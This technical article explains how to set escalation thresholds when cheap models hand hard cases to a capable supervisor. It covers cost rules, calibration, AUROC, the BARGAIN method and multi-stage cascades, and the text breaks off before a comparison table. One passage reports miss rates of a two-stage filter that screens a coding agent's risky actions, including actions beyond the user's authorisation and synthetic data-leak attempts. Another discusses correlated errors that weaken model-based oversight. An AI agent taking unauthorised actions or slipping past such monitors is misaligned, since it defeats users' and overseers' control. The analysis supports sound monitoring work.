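# Escalation Thresholds When One Capable Model Supervises Many Cheap Executors

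## What an escalation threshold decides

An escalation threshold is the confidence score below which a cheap automated worker passes a case to a more capable one. Organisations need a threshold when they give routine work to small language models, scripts or robots and keep an expensive supervisor, either a model or a person, for the hard cases. If the threshold is too high, the supervisor spends time on cases the workers could have handled, and if it is too low, mistakes get through that the supervisor would have caught.

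Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a commercial version. A small model, Haiku or Sonnet, carries out a task from start to finish and consults the larger model Opus when it reaches a decision it cannot reasonably solve. Opus sends back a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus to consult. The pair scored 29% below Sonnet working alone, but cost 85% less per task.

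In that design, the small model either asks for advice or carries on, without a confidence score. Its behaviour still implies a threshold, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured for eight language models in *Act or Escalate?*. They gave each model decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, together with a hint of known accuracy, and estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. That point was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. A firm that swaps one for the other changes how much work reaches its supervisor, perhaps unintentionally.

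### The parts of the arrangement

The executor is the cheap model, and the supervisor is the capable one. An escalation occurs when a case, a question or control passes from the executor to the supervisor. The escalation rate is the share of cases that are escalated.

A confidence score is any number meant to rise with the chance that the executor is right. If an executor answers the same question ten times and eight of the answers agree, its score for that question could be 0.8. The executor would then escalate the question if the threshold were 0.85, but keep it if the threshold were 0.75. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right, so the quality of the score needs to be checked separately.

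The supervisor's answer takes time and may never come, so the executor also needs a fallback, which is what it does while it waits or if nobody replies. For example, a delivery robot can stand still, and a payment program can hold the payment.

An executor's policy is whatever determines its behaviour, whether model weights, written instructions, code or rules, and it includes the rule for escalating. Executors in a fleet often share one policy. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) assumes this for a fleet of robots under one human operator and retrains the shared policy on the operator's interventions, so that help given to one robot can improve them all. But a fault in a shared policy can make every executor worse, and the stakes are higher still when the supervisor is allowed to rewrite the policy.

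### Two ways to err

The executor either keeps each case or escalates it, and it would get the case either right or wrong on its own.

| | Executor would be right | Executor would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Executor keeps the case | Correct result at the low price | Silent error |
| Executor escalates the case | Needless escalation | Correct result if the supervisor succeeds |

A needless escalation spends the supervisor's time and money on a case the executor would have got right. A silent error is a mistake the executor did not escalate. For a given score, raising the threshold reduces silent errors but increases needless escalations. The best threshold depends on how bad a silent error is relative to a needless escalation, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive it from that ratio.

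Needless escalations are also easier to notice than silent errors. The supervisor sees each needless escalation and can count it, but a silent error may go unnoticed until a customer complains or someone audits a sample of the cases the executors kept. An operator who looks only at escalated cases will therefore miss these errors and be tempted to set the threshold too low.

Escalating a case that the executor would get wrong does not guarantee a better result. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) separates easy questions that the small and large models both get right, middling ones that only the large model gets right, and hard ones that both get wrong. Escalation helps only with the middling questions, but a score that only tracks difficulty will escalate the hardest ones first. This problem appeared on PopQA, a set of factual questions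 about people and things of varying fame, where neither model had the knowledge that many answers required. Escalation occasionally does harm, when the supervisor gets wrong a question that the executor had right.

### Calibration and AUROC

An executor is calibrated when the probabilities it states match its observed success rates. If it scores 100 cases at 80% and about 80 succeed, it is calibrated at that level. If only 65 succeed, it is overconfident, and with a 75% threshold it will keep all 100 cases even though their actual success rate is well below 75%. An underconfident executor fills the supervisor's queue with cases the supervisor doesn't need to review.

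In experiments, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without a hint. The estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and case type, so overconfidence was more common than underconfidence. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but for particular groups of cases it ranged from 38 points too low (loan applications) to 27 points too high (toxic comments). A single threshold for all of these cases would be too strict for some and too lax for the rest.

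Correcting the scores helps. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) paired an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter one on five datasets of questions and programming tasks. The pair was more accurate with calibrated scores than with raw ones, for any given share of cases left to the small model. The gain almost vanished on a set of images, because the small model there was already well calibrated.

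AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It depends only on the order of the scores. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. If an executor's three successes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two failures score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of a success with a failure. The success scores higher in five of them (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

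Measured AUROCs cover most of the range from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Pishehvar and colleagues measured how much a small model's repeated answers disagreed in meaning, and this signal identified the model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. A signal that needs less computation, based on the outcomes of similar past questions, reached 0.908 on one dataset but only 0.518, barely better than chance, on another. A high AUROC on one kind of work may therefore not carry over to another.

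A score can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. An executor that succeeds on 80% of its cases and scores every one of them 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. No threshold or rescaling can separate its failures from its successes, because every case has the same score. Halving every score ruins calibration but doesn't change the AUROC, and an operator could still use the halved scores by testing thresholds on cases with known outcomes.

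### Where the evidence comes from

Computer vision has an early, well-measured example of an escalation threshold in the cascade, a chain in which a fast stage runs first and passes on the cases it should not settle. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, built a face detector that examines every small window of an image, though very few windows contain a face. The first stage checks two patterns of light and dark. They set its threshold to pass every face in a validation set, which meant also passing 40% of the windows without one. The full cascade had 38 stages and over 6,000 features, yet on a difficult test of 75 million windows it needed only about 10 feature evaluations per window. Viola and Jones accepted many needless escalations to avoid silent errors, which is sensible when each stage takes only slightly more computation than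 the one before.

Language models brought the same problem back, with far larger price differences between stages. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish routing from cascading. A router picks the model for a case before any model has tried it, while a cascade lets the small model answer first and escalates if the answer looks inadequate. The cascade has more information for its decision, but every case incurs the cost of the small model's attempt. Routers are now an ordinary commercial product. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) describes one that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of the large model Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

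Robots and driverless vehicles operate in the physical world, where a case cannot always wait. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) describes the usual scheme for vehicles. In certain circumstances, the vehicle can request help from a remote person, who gives guidance but does not drive. If the situation exceeds what the designers provided for, the vehicle brings itself to a "minimal risk condition", typically a safe stop. The vocabulary published by the British standards body BSI (2023) draws the same boundary, and its definition of remote assistance excludes any intervention needed immediately for safety. Other robots hand full control to a person, who steers them through the difficulty. With both approaches, this field has had to think hardest about fallbacks and the limits of the people who respond to requests for help.

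### A person or a model as supervisor

When the supervisor is a person, attention is the scarce resource. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, lists several difficulties for the operator, including staying aware of a distant situation, dealing with connection delays and switching between vehicles. Swamy and colleagues had twelve participants each manage twelve simulated robots, and the participants did significantly better when software chose which robot to control next. *HELP* (2026), a system for training robots, reduces switching by having one person only take over robots remotely while a colleague on the floor watches and resets them.

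The number of executors one supervisor can serve, called the fan-out, depends heavily on the kind of help the supervisor gives. In *HELP*, two people look after twelve robots, and the operator has to do a robot's work by hand until the trouble is over. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 robotaxis, which keep driving themselves while the assistants advise them.

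A model supervisor is easier to multiply than a human one, because its owner can pay to run many copies side by side and none of them gets tired. But it may make the same mistakes as the executor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more alike as models become more capable. Shared errors directly affect a supervisor that checks an executor's answers. Kim and colleagues showed that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer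 as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

People seem to err more independently of one another than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This is only suggestive for a fleet owner, because neither figure measures how often a human supervisor repeats a model executor's mistake. It is safer to measure any supervisor's accuracy on the cases that reach it than to rely on a general benchmark, where a high score may come mostly from questions the executor would also have answered correctly.

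### The worked fleet

One fictional fleet supplies the numbers for the calculations that follow. All its figures are inventions, and no real system stands behind them.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Executors | 200, all with the same policy |
| Work | 30 tasks an hour for each executor, 6,000 in all |
| Executor's accuracy | Right on 90% of tasks |
| Supervisor's accuracy | Right on 95% of the cases it receives |
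| Cost of an escalation | $0.10 and 20 seconds of the supervisor's time |
| Cost of an uncorrected error | $2 |

The 90% figure covers all tasks, while the supervisor's 95% accuracy applies only to escalated cases. Each escalation costs ten cents and takes 20 seconds, whether or not the executor needed help. The $2 cost applies both to silent errors and to escalated cases that the supervisor gets wrong. The least realistic assumption is that the supervisor's accuracy stays at 95% regardless of which cases are escalated. A supervisor that tends to make the same mistakes as the executors would do worse on their real failures than on needless escalations, so its accuracy would change with the threshold.

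## Setting the threshold from costs and labelled examples

The fleet's invented costs are enough to set its threshold. Suppose an executor has just attempted a case. Let p be the chance that its answer is right, and q the chance that the supervisor would get the case right. Escalating costs g, and an error costs L.

### The cost rule

If the executor keeps the case, the expected cost is the chance of an error times its price, (1 − p)L. If it escalates, the operator pays g for certain and still risks an error by the supervisor, so the expected cost is g + (1 − q)L. Escalation is cheaper when

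g + (1 − q)L < (1 − p)L.

Dividing both sides by L gives g/L + 1 − q < 1 − p, which rearranges to

p < q − g/L.

The threshold is therefore q − g/L. The executor's running cost does not affect it, because the operator has paid for the attempt either way. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold that changes during the task and reaches this same value when the executor has finished its answer.

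In the fleet, q is 0.95 and g/L is $0.10/$2, or 0.05, so the threshold is 0.90. A task with p = 0.80 costs 40 cents on average if the executor keeps it and 20 cents if the executor escalates it. With p = 0.93, keeping the task costs 14 cents on average and escalating it still costs 20 cents.

The threshold never rises above q, however expensive errors become, because a supervisor that is right 95% of the time can't improve on an executor that is right 96% of the time. If an error cost $20 instead of $2, the fleet's threshold would rise only from 0.90 to 0.945. If an error cost 20 cents, the threshold would fall to 0.45.

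With a perfect supervisor, q is 1 and the threshold becomes 1 − g/L. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, for example, the threshold is 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the executor's probabilities are calibrated. Their supervisor is a person whose judgement defines the right answer, so escalation cannot cause an error.

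*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces the cost-based version of the perfect-supervisor rule to Chow (1970). Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, place Chow's work in character recognition for scanned business documents. A machine that could not read a character reliably could reject it, at a fixed cost, instead of guessing. Chow's rule rejects when the probability of the best guess falls below one minus the ratio of the rejection cost to the error cost. It assumes that no mistake happens after a rejection. Applied to the fleet, it would give a threshold of 0.95, and every task between 0.90 and 0.95 would go to the supervisor at a loss.

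### What the fleet saves

Suppose that 600 of the 6,000 tasks an hour fall below the threshold, and that the executors would have got half of those wrong.

| Policy | Escalation fees | Silent errors | Supervisor's errors | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | $0 | 600 × $2 | none | $1,200 |
| Always escalate | $600 | none | 300 × $2 | $1,200 |
| Escalate 600, supervisor right on 95% | $60 | 300 × $2 | 30 × $2 | $720 |
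| Escalate 600, supervisor right on 70% | $60 | 300 × $2 | 180 × $2 | $1,020 |

Never escalating and always escalating cost the same because the executors' average accuracy, 90%, happens to equal the threshold. All the saving comes from choosing which tasks to escalate. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor can take all 600 cases each hour, which at 20 seconds each is 3 hours and 20 minutes of work.

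The last row of the table changes only the supervisor's accuracy on the cases it receives. At 70%, escalation saves $180 an hour instead of $480, and the right threshold drops to 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. An operator who took the 95% figure from a general test would leave the threshold at 0.90 and lose money on every task with p between 0.65 and 0.90. A task with p = 0.80, for instance, would cost 70 cents to escalate and 40 cents to keep. Measuring q on the hard cases that the executors escalate avoids that loss.

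A supervisor can be almost as accurate on escalated queries as on all queries. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, tested this on a commercial task, extracting camera settings from photo-search queries, with a 4-billion-parameter model as executor and a 12-billion-parameter model as supervisor. The supervisor's F1 (an accuracy measure that counts both missed and wrongly added items) was 0.928 on the escalated queries and 0.932 on all of them. Kotte warns that the gap could be much wider where the executor's hard cases are also hard for the supervisor, as they were on PopQA.

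### When the executor's confidence is enough

Strictly, q varies from case to case, just as p does. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best possible rule escalates exactly when the supervisor's chance of being right on a case exceeds the executor's by more than a fixed amount, or q − p > g/L in the notation used here. But the supervisor's confidence in a case is known only after paying to run the supervisor on it, so most cascades use only p.

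Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that confidence alone gives the best available trade-off between accuracy and escalation rate if it ranks cases in the same order as p − q. This holds if the supervisor is equally accurate on all cases, or if its accuracy falls more slowly than the executor's as cases get harder. For example, if p falls from 0.90 to 0.50 while q falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the benefit of escalating grows from 5 to 35 percentage points.

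They identify three situations in which the order breaks down:

- **A specialist supervisor.** Suppose an executor has a 50% chance of being right on handwritten forms and 70% on contracts, while the supervisor gets 40% of the forms and 98% of the contracts. A threshold of 0.60 escalates the forms, which the supervisor makes worse, and keeps the contracts, which it would have improved.
- **Noisy labels.** Where the recorded answers are partly random, both models do no better than chance. The executor's low confidence sends these cases up for no gain.
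- **A change in the work.** Confidence fitted to old cases may be a poor guide to new ones, even if the supervisor handles both well.

They remedy this by training a small extra model on labelled cases to predict the supervisor's advantage, then using its prediction instead of the executor's confidence to decide when to escalate. In experiments covering all three situations, this worked significantly better than confidence alone. The method requires cases that both models have answered, which the operator also needs to measure q.

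### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule needs p to be a real probability, and raw confidence scores seldom are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that the extra cost of a constant bias grows with the size of the bias. If every score is 10 points too high, for example, executors applying a threshold of 0.90 will in effect escalate only when p is below 0.80. Moving the threshold by 10 points corrects this constant bias, but not a bias that differs between kinds of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer.

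An operator with labelled examples can convert the scores into probabilities before applying the rule. Kotte did this with 22,500 queries, using isotonic regression to fit a curve from the small model's uncertainty to its observed error rate. This method ensures that the predicted error rate never falls as uncertainty rises. The average gap between predicted and observed error rates shrank from 12 points to 3.

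Kotte reports that the resulting cascade cost 31% less than running the large model on everything, with an F1 of 0.91. This saving is overstated because the cost formula includes only the large model's cost for escalated queries, although the small model has to answer first to produce the score. The reported costs imply that the cascade escalated about 53% of queries, and adding the small model's cost for those reduces the saving to about 13%.

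The curve keeps the cases in the same order, apart from ties, so it barely affects the AUROC. Its advantage is that when prices change, the operator can recompute q − g/L without labelling more cases.

The alternative is to compare candidate cut-offs by their results, without using probabilities. Suppose the fleet's owner runs both the executor and the supervisor on 1,000 past tasks, checks the answers and finds that the executor got 100 wrong. The table shows invented results for three cut-offs on an uncalibrated score.

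| Cut-off | Tasks escalated | Executor's errors among them | Cost, supervisor 95% right | Cost, supervisor 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $200 | $200 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 | $150 | $175 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 50 | $120 | $170 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 65 | $130 | $280 |

A cut-off of 0.6 costs the least in both columns. With the weaker supervisor, a cut-off of 0.8 costs more than never escalating. The owner counts the supervisor's actual errors, so they don't need to assume a value for q.

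*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) applies the same idea to educational assessment, with three pairs of models that each scored 2,100 decisions. It tries every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99 and selects the cheapest one that keeps kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's. One small model, Gemini Lite, gave confidence values so close together that no cut-off came near the large model's accuracy.

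### BARGAIN

Many operators would rather state an accuracy target than put a price on an error. BARGAIN, a method that Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, designed for processing large sets of documents, finds a cut-off for such a target. hamel.dev's *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade* gives a simplified recipe: label about 500 records with the large model, try every observed confidence value as a cut-off, and keep the cheapest one that meets the target. The full method chooses its sample as it goes:

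1. The operator sets a target, such as 90% agreement with the large model, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.
2. BARGAIN sorts the records by the small model's confidence and marks about 20 evenly spaced candidate cut-offs.
3. Starting with the highest, it draws random records from above the cut-off, gets the large model's label for each, and tests whether the small model agrees often enough.
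4. If the cut-off passes, BARGAIN moves down to the next. If more labels seem unlikely to settle the matter, it stops and returns the last cut-off that passed.

A lower cut-off means fewer calls to the large model, so the last cut-off to pass is also the cheapest. Starting with the highest cut-off avoids labelling low-confidence records that would go to the large model anyway.

The test in step 3 has to allow for luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives a margin that, for a given chance of error, depends only on the number of labels. With 50 labels and a 10% chance of error, the margin is 15 percentage points, so even 50 agreements out of 50 cannot confirm a 90% target, which would take 116 agreements in a row.

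BARGAIN instead uses a test by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on agreement each time the large model labels a record. The odds are fair if the true agreement rate is exactly 90%, so if the rate is 90% or lower, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. A cut-off passes when the stake reaches 10. Betting the whole stake each time would get there after 22 agreements in a row, but would lose everything at the first disagreement. BARGAIN sizes its bets by how much the results have varied so far, which makes the test quick when the small model is nearly always right. It can also check the stake after every label without weakening the guarantee.

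BARGAIN can test each of the 20 cut-offs at the full 10% error allowance because it stops at the first failure. It can return a bad cut-off only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it tests, and the chance of that is at most 10%. Without this stopping rule, each extra test would add another chance of passing a bad cut-off. Splitting the allowance across the 20 tests, at 0.5% each, would keep the total risk within 10% but require many more labels.

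Zeighami and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with a 90% target. Four of these contained roughly 1,000 texts each, with GPT-4o mini as the small model and GPT-4o as the large one. A single cut-off avoided between 42% and 48% of the calls to GPT-4o on game reviews, court opinions and Wikipedia discussions, but none on film scripts. Using separate cut-offs for "yes" and "no" answers avoided 11% of the calls on film scripts, much as the work on multiple thresholds in 2000 would suggest. An earlier method, SUPG, avoided between 1.5% and 24% on the same four datasets. SUPG relies on an approximation that is reliable only for large samples. On a dataset that Zeighami and colleagues altered to expose this weakness, it missed a recall target in more than 75% of runs, when at most 10% were allowed to miss it.

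### What the guarantee covers

BARGAIN guarantees agreement with the large model, not correctness. If the fleet's supervisor is right on 95% of all tasks and the final answers agree with it on 90%, the guarantee ensures only 85% accuracy, which is less than the executors achieve alone. Actual accuracy will usually be higher, since the executor will be right in some of the disagreements. An operator who needs to know the actual accuracy has to check a sample of the final answers against correct ones.

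The guarantee also covers only the fixed collection of records that the sample came from. A fleet receives new tasks every hour, and if their mix changes, the cut-off has to be set again with new labels. The guarantee doesn't ensure any saving either, because it holds even when the scores are useless, in which case BARGAIN sends nearly everything to the large model.

The method is stricter than it needs to be in one respect. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* that BARGAIN certifies only the records the small model keeps. The large model answers the rest, so those agree with it automatically. If the small model keeps half the records and agrees with the large model on 90% of them, overall agreement is 95%, and an operator who asked for 90% pays for more agreement than they requested.

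A 90% accuracy target is also different from a threshold of 0.90, because the target applies to the average over a group of tasks, while the cost rule applies to the single task at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the fleet's executors keep 5,400 tasks an hour and get 94% of them right, because most of those tasks score well above 0.90. Lowering the threshold until average accuracy fell to 90% would make the executors keep many tasks that are cheaper to escalate.

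With the simplified recipe, the cut-off that looks best on 500 records may do so partly because of quirks in those records. *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (2026) addresses this by randomly splitting the labelled sample into two parts of at least 75 documents each, using one to propose thresholds and the other to test them. If no set of thresholds passes, every document goes to the large model.

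When a cascade saves little, the problem may be the scores or the choice of cut-off. Hou and colleagues separate the two by labelling everything afterwards and computing the largest saving that any cut-off on those scores could have achieved. If that maximum is low, the operator needs a better score. If the maximum is high but the actual saving is low, the problem is the calibration step, which chose the cut-off. Hou and colleagues found both problems in all four systems they compared, including BARGAIN.

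### Several stages

Viola and Jones's face detector accepts a window only if every stage passes it, so the stages' pass rates multiply, and no later stage can recover a face that an earlier one rejected. If each of ten stages passes 99% of the faces and 30% of the other windows that reach it, the whole chain passes about 90% of the faces (0.99^10) and about 0.0006% of the other windows (0.30^10). In a test of 75 million windows, that would leave about 440 false alarms.

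Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same structure in Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. A filter checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. In the first stage, a model gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions it allows run without further review, while the same model reviews flagged actions again, reasoning step by step.

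| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, but also about 11% of the unauthorised ones. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

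Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how much harm an error does and how rare dangerous actions are. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the second stage would remove about 810 needless blocks and let through about one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile if a dangerous action means a messy folder, but not if it means a deleted database. The agent also stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

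Anthropic has since strengthened the filter. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the filter blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a coding study. The paid testers who reviewed the same commands by hand blocked 13.6%.

When a cascade has two or more thresholds, tuning them one at a time can waste money, because each threshold changes which cases reach the next. *CascadeFilter* (2026) puts two small models in front of a large one and chooses both thresholds together. It uses a betting test from the same family as BARGAIN's, but applies it to the error of the whole cascade, and it reuses one labelled sample for every pair of thresholds it considers.

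### How many models a cascade needs

In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) asks how many models a cascade should have and where to put the thresholds between them. He derives a condition that any optimal set of thresholds must satisfy. Escalating the cases that sit exactly on a threshold brings an expected gain in accuracy and an expected cost, which includes the cost of any later escalations. At the optimum, the ratio of this gain to this cost is the same at every threshold.

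When the ratios are unequal, the operator can get more right answers for the same total spending. Suppose an extra dollar spent on escalation yields four more right answers at the first threshold and one at the second. Lowering the second threshold to save a dollar and raising the first to spend it gives a net gain of three right answers. The operator can keep shifting money until the ratios are equal.

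With two models there is only one threshold, and the condition reduces to the cost rule. The gain at the boundary is q − p and the cost is g. If an error costs L, a dollar is worth 1/L of a right answer, so (q − p)/g = 1/L and p = q − g/L. As a practical check, Bouchard built a search that moves escalations from thresholds with a low gain-to-cost ratio to those with a high one. On new questions, its average accuracy stayed within 0.12 points of that achieved by searching every possible placement.

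He used a pool of eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7. The five benchmarks covered mathematics (MATH), general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU), factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench). He tried nine confidence scores, five computed from the probabilities of the words in the answer and four trained on labelled examples. For each of 500 budgets, he chose the best models and thresholds on half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half. He repeated this with 50 random splits.

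Cascades of two models beat the best single model for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the score. Two of the trained scores predicted the benefit of escalating, as Jitkrittum and colleagues recommend. One of them, based on the question and answer text, gave the largest gain of the nine scores on three benchmarks but the smallest on MMLU.

Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. Some deeper cascades did worse, by as much as 4.5 points on SimpleQA. This is partly due to overfitting, since more models and thresholds give more ways to fit the calibration questions by chance. But when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, which removes the penalty for overfitting, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

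### Shared difficulty

Bouchard's explanation is that most confidence scores measure how hard a question is, and a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the next. He proves a formula for how much a score improves on escalating the same number of cases at random, averaged over all escalation rates. For a two-model cascade, the improvement is

a(1 − a)(A − ½) − b(1 − b)(B − ½).

Here a and b are the accuracies of the executor and the supervisor over all cases. A is the AUROC of the executor's score for predicting whether the executor is correct, and B is the AUROC of the same score for predicting whether the supervisor is correct. The second term penalizes escalating cases that the supervisor will also fail.

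Suppose an executor is right 70% of the time, its supervisor is right 85% of the time, and a score predicts the executor's mistakes with an AUROC of A = 0.80. If the score carries no information about the supervisor's mistakes (B = 0.50), escalating by score beats random escalation by 6.3 points. If it predicts the supervisor's mistakes as well as the executor's (B = 0.80), the advantage shrinks to 2.5 points. The usual check on a score measures only A, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

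To test the explanation, Bouchard replaced the real scores with simulated ones. When a score had an AUROC of 0.9 and depended only on whether its own model was right, a third model became useful on four of the five benchmarks, adding between 0.44 points on MATH and 1.07 on TriviaQA. He then kept the AUROC at 0.9 but mixed in each question's general difficulty, measured by how many of the other seven models got it wrong. When he mixed in as much difficulty as that AUROC allowed, the third model's contribution on those four benchmarks fell slightly below zero. On SimpleQA, escalating by score became worse than escalating at random.

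Real scores fall far short of the favourable case. Confidence-based scores predicted the first model's correctness with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80. Changing the models' prices made little difference. Across nine price patterns, adding a third model never helped on four of the benchmarks. These results come from one pool of models and from questions with a single right answer. They are also averaged over budgets, so a deeper cascade may still do better at a particular budget. The models were ready-made, whereas Viola and Jones trained each stage on the windows that earlier stages had failed to reject. Each stage was therefore less likely to repeat earlier errors, which is partly why they could benefit from 38 stages.

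The executor can also save money by declining a case instead of escalating it when a very low score suggests that the supervisor will fail too. Zellinger and colleagues gave the small model a second, lower threshold for this purpose and compared sixteen two-model cascades with versions in which only the large model could decline. Averaged over six benchmarks, the second threshold cut costs by 13% and errors by 5%, but raised the share of declined questions by 4.1 percentage points. A combined measure of errors, cost and declined questions improved on five benchmarks and worsened on TriviaQA.

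The cost rule also applies to declining a task, perhaps by holding a payment until the next day. Suppose that declining costs the fleet 50 cents. Declining is then cheaper than keeping the task when p is below 0.75, and cheaper than escalating it when q is below 0.80. With the weaker supervisor, which is right on 70% of the 600 hard tasks, each escalation costs 70 cents on average. Declining all 600 would cut the fleet's hourly cost from $1,020 to $900.

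## Choosing a signal that an executor is likely to fail

The cost rule sets the threshold, but the saving depends on the score. If the fleet escalated 600 tasks an hour at random, instead of the 600 with the lowest scores, it would save nothing. Operators can choose among many signals, which differ in price and in which mistakes they miss.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. An operator can turn the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a score with almost no extra computation.

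The simplest score multiplies the token probabilities together, which penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens scores 0.59 and an answer of fifty scores 0.005. Averaging removes this penalty, but one doubtful token, such as a digit in an account number, can then have little effect on the score. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) tests both methods and a third that uses a chosen quantile of the probabilities, such as that of the least likely tokens.

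All these scores mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model will score low on a correct answer if its probability is split between two phrasings, and it will score high when it repeats a common misconception. Many commercial providers also don't reveal token probabilities, so their customers can't use this method.

### A trained predictor of success

An operator with enough labelled cases can train a small model to read a question and the executor's answer and predict whether the answer is right. FrugalGPT, a language-model cascade from 2023, does this with DistilBERT, a small text classifier. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that FrugalGPT needs at least 500 labelled examples for each stage and that the operator must retrain the classifier for every new task or change of model.

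A trained predictor takes little compute to run and can learn which errors a particular executor tends to make, such as misreading handwritten dates. It is less dependable on work unlike its training examples. In Bouchard's comparison, the predictor that read questions and answers ranged from best to worst depending on the benchmark. Kolawole and colleagues found that FrugalGPT's predictor escalated more as tasks became harder, which eliminated much of the saving.

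### Disagreement between cheap models

Different models often make different mistakes, so an answer is more likely to be right if several cheap models give it independently. In agreement-based cascading, Kolawole and colleagues run a few cheap models on each case and escalate the case unless a large enough share of them give the same answer. This method doesn't need a trained predictor or token probabilities.

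They use about 100 labelled cases to choose the required share, aiming to keep wrongly accepted answers below a limit such as 1% or 5% of all cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimated share changed little when they added more examples. But 100 cases are too few to confirm a limit as strict as 1%, because even if none of them was wrongly accepted, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The share is also a coarse score. With three models, the operator can only require two or all three to agree.

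The cost depends on the price gap. If each of k cheap models costs a fraction γ of the supervisor's price, and the escalation rate is e, then the cascade costs

kγ + e

times as much as sending everything to the supervisor. In September 2024, three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters cost $0.58 per million tokens between them, and Llama 3.1 405B cost $5.00. The three models therefore added 12% of the large model's price, and the cascade saved money as long as it escalated fewer than 88% of cases. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama as supervisor, at $0.88, they added 66%, so the escalation rate had to stay below 34%. Running the cheap models in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the fees.

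Kolawole and colleagues compared their method with FrugalGPT and two other cascades on four text tasks, including school mathematics and news headlines. Their method was about as accurate as the others or more accurate, and it cost between a twenty-fifth and a half as much.

Votes don't work for longer texts, because two good summaries rarely use the same words. Soiffer and colleagues instead measure how similar the answers are in meaning, for example by converting each one into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. They return the answer with the highest average similarity to the others and use that average as the confidence score. The table compares this method with the best token-probability score when both cascades were limited to 40% of the computation that a 70-billion-parameter model would need.

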